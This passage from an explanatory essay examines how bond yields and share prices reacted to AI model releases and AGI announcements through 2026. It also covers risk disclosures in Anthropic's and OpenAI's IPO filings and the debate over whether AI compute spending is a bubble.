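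A basic economic model supports that answer. With θ set to 2, the model can explain the fall in yields in two ways. Each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy with no scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first explanation adds up to a drop of 1.47 points in expected annual growth. It is hard to believe that investors became that much gloomier about the economy because AI was improving, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

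There are several other possible explanations for yields falling while expected growth rises. Caleb Maresca suggests that AI could shift wealth towards shareholders, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. Ricardo Caballero argues that because rich households save a larger share of their income, demand for safe assets would rise if AI made those households richer.

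The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a third explanation, from Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, which would make US government debt safer and lower its yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it. The bond manager PIMCO, which benefits when customers expect bond prices to rise, thinks that both extra saving and better public finances could hold interest rates down.

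Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their makers control, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Closed models probably leave more of the profit with a few companies, so this pattern fits the explanations based on who gains better than it fits a general loss of faith in growth.

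The timing leaves some doubt about whether the releases caused yields to fall. Yields began to drop 10 to 15 trading days beforehand, perhaps because outside experts often get early access to models. Some releases also came close to other news, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before GPT-4 came out. Yields still fall after good news whichever three dates Andrews and Farboodi remove, but for some choices of dates the falls are no longer statistically significant.

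Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but a safer conclusion is that investors seem to treat new models as news about more than the AI industry. The study doesn't measure reactions to declarations of AGI, because it uses the dates of product releases, the last of which came nine months before Astra. It also found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 index of large US companies or in Nvidia's shares.

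### Four episodes in share prices

Nvidia lost 17% of its value, about $590 billion, on Monday 27 January 2025, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US history. Investors had spent the weekend reading about DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to match leading American models at a much lower cost. If anything, R1 made powerful AI look closer, so the fall makes sense only if investors changed their minds about who would profit, since cheaper AI might need fewer Nvidia chips. R1 had been public for a week by then, so investors were reacting to the attention as well as the model. The shares regained about 9% the next day.

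GPT-5 had a slower effect. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index closed at a record on 8 August 2025, the day after the launch. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes how disappointment with the model then helped to turn executives and officials against the term "AGI". On 19 August, shares in the software company Palantir fell by about 9% and Nvidia's fell by 3.5%. By then, Altman had agreed that investors were overexcited about AI, and a widely shared MIT report had found that 95% of companies' generative AI projects produced no measurable return. Investors were also waiting for a speech by the head of the US central bank, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to GPT-5.

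In February 2026, investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace. Anthropic had released a set of add-ons that let its Claude assistant do legal, financial and marketing work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell by about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell by about 20%. Software, data and finance companies lost roughly $285 billion in market value that day. Investors were reacting to a product that did some of the same work as the companies they owned. Nobody had declared AGI, and Matt Shumer didn't post his essay until a week later. Many of the companies were also reporting results around then, which may explain some of the individual falls.

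The declarations of September 2026 had no visible effect of that size. On 3 September the S&P 500 rose by 1.1%, Microsoft by 2.7% and Nvidia by 1.8%. Veiga attributes the day's gains to a rally in big technology companies and lower bond yields, and mentions a central banker's remarks that made an interest rate rise look less likely. Nvidia had also just announced that it would buy the AI platform Hugging Face for $13 billion. Franzen published his report of Astra's launch at 2 p.m. New York time, two hours before trading closed, so most of the day's trading came before the public announcement. Minute-by-minute prices would be a better test of whether the announcement affected the market.

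Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on a Sunday, and US markets were closed the next day for a public holiday. The S&P 500 fell when trading resumed on Tuesday. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) reports that the index fell for a fourth straight day on Thursday, and attributes that day's loss to oil prices. Any lift from Huang's post was too small to distinguish from the effects of the war.

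OpenAI's shares might have been a better guide to investors' reaction, but the company was still private. Investors could invest in it only through firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia, whose value also depends on many other things.

### What companies tell investors in writing

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that it was "smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to put some of that talk in a registration document called an S-1. Buyers can sue over an important false statement or omission in it, usually without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them, so companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

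Anthropic's S-1 became public in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. The company also lists its dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as risks. The risk section is 93 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

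A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows 69,800 words of risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length is a poor measure of danger, though. The quantum computing company Quantinuum ranks second on the chart, with 50,400 words, so some of the length probably reflects how lawyers now write about unfamiliar technology.

Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock-market flotations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the same filing plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems of controlling AI as ordinary technical ones. Both can be right, because Mills compares the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic has said elsewhere.

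Mowshowitz reads the filing's main milestone as recursive self-improvement rather than AGI. He describes the core business plan as "closing the loop" in this way, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not. This gives investors something more specific to watch for than "the AGI era", such as the share of research that AI does or how much it speeds the work up. This expectation also puts competitive pressure on Anthropic to reach the stage that many safety researchers fear most.

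On its website in 2023, OpenAI advised investors in its for-profit arm to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This resembles the interest-rate argument, because an investor who took the warning literally would have little reason to save through OpenAI or anyone else. Investors who continued must have expected profits before that world arrived, or thought that money would still matter in it.

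CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company submitted an S-1 in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, adds that OpenAI had not decided when to sell shares. A confidential filing goes only to the regulator, so outsiders could not check what Brockman said at the September briefing against the risks OpenAI had described in the filing.

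Companies use much looser language at a launch than in a prospectus. According to Franzen, OpenAI's launch materials called Astra "the world’s best computer use model", a claim that testers could check by comparing it with rival models. "Welcome to the AGI era" is harder to prove false. American courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague corporate optimism because they find that no reasonable investor would rely on it. If OpenAI's prospectus says that the company has built AGI, its lawyers will presumably want to define the term.

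### Spending, revenue and the bubble argument

Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and he expects it to need more. The company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, about a sixth of that commitment. Most of the rest has to come from future customers or new investors. OpenAI faced a similar gap in November 2025, when Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its revenue was then running at about $20 billion a year.

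Companies sign such contracts years before they know how much demand there will be. To a company that expects AGI soon, overspending looks like a smaller mistake than running short of computing power and possibly losing the whole market. If AI turns out to be useful but falls short of AGI, the company will still owe the money. A belief in AGI can therefore lead to construction long before anyone can test the belief.

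People who think AI is in a bubble can accept that it will change the world and still argue that investors are paying more than the eventual profits can justify. Investors can lose most of their money even when they are right that a new era has begun. The internet changed the world, but investors who bought shares in the network company Cisco at their peak in March 2000 had to wait until December 2025 for the price to recover. Telephone companies laid far more cable than anyone then needed, and several went bankrupt before other businesses found a use for it.

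If Caballero is right about why bond yields fall, a bubble could last longer, because lower interest rates support high share prices and more investment. Share prices could then stay high for some time without new evidence about what AI can do.

Defenders of the spending point out that customers are already paying, whether or not anyone declares AGI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The company's filing also shows a loss of about $80 billion, but this came from an accounting rule that required Anthropic to record its convertible notes as a larger debt when its shares became more valuable. Few companies in the 2000 bubble had a cash surplus while growing so fast.

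The surplus is good evidence of a real business, but it does not show that the price is justified. It is small compared with $800 billion of commitments, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's rapid growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to have picked up since. Investors who pay a price that assumes years of very fast growth can lose money if growth is slower than that, even if it is still fast.

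Rising revenue also makes it harder to infer investors' beliefs about AGI from share prices. In the example at the start, the price rose from 190 to 280 because the chance of AGI doubled. If the chance had stayed at 10% while the ordinary business doubled in value from 100 to 200, the price would also have reached 280, since 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 280. An outsider would need the company's accounts to tell which had happened.
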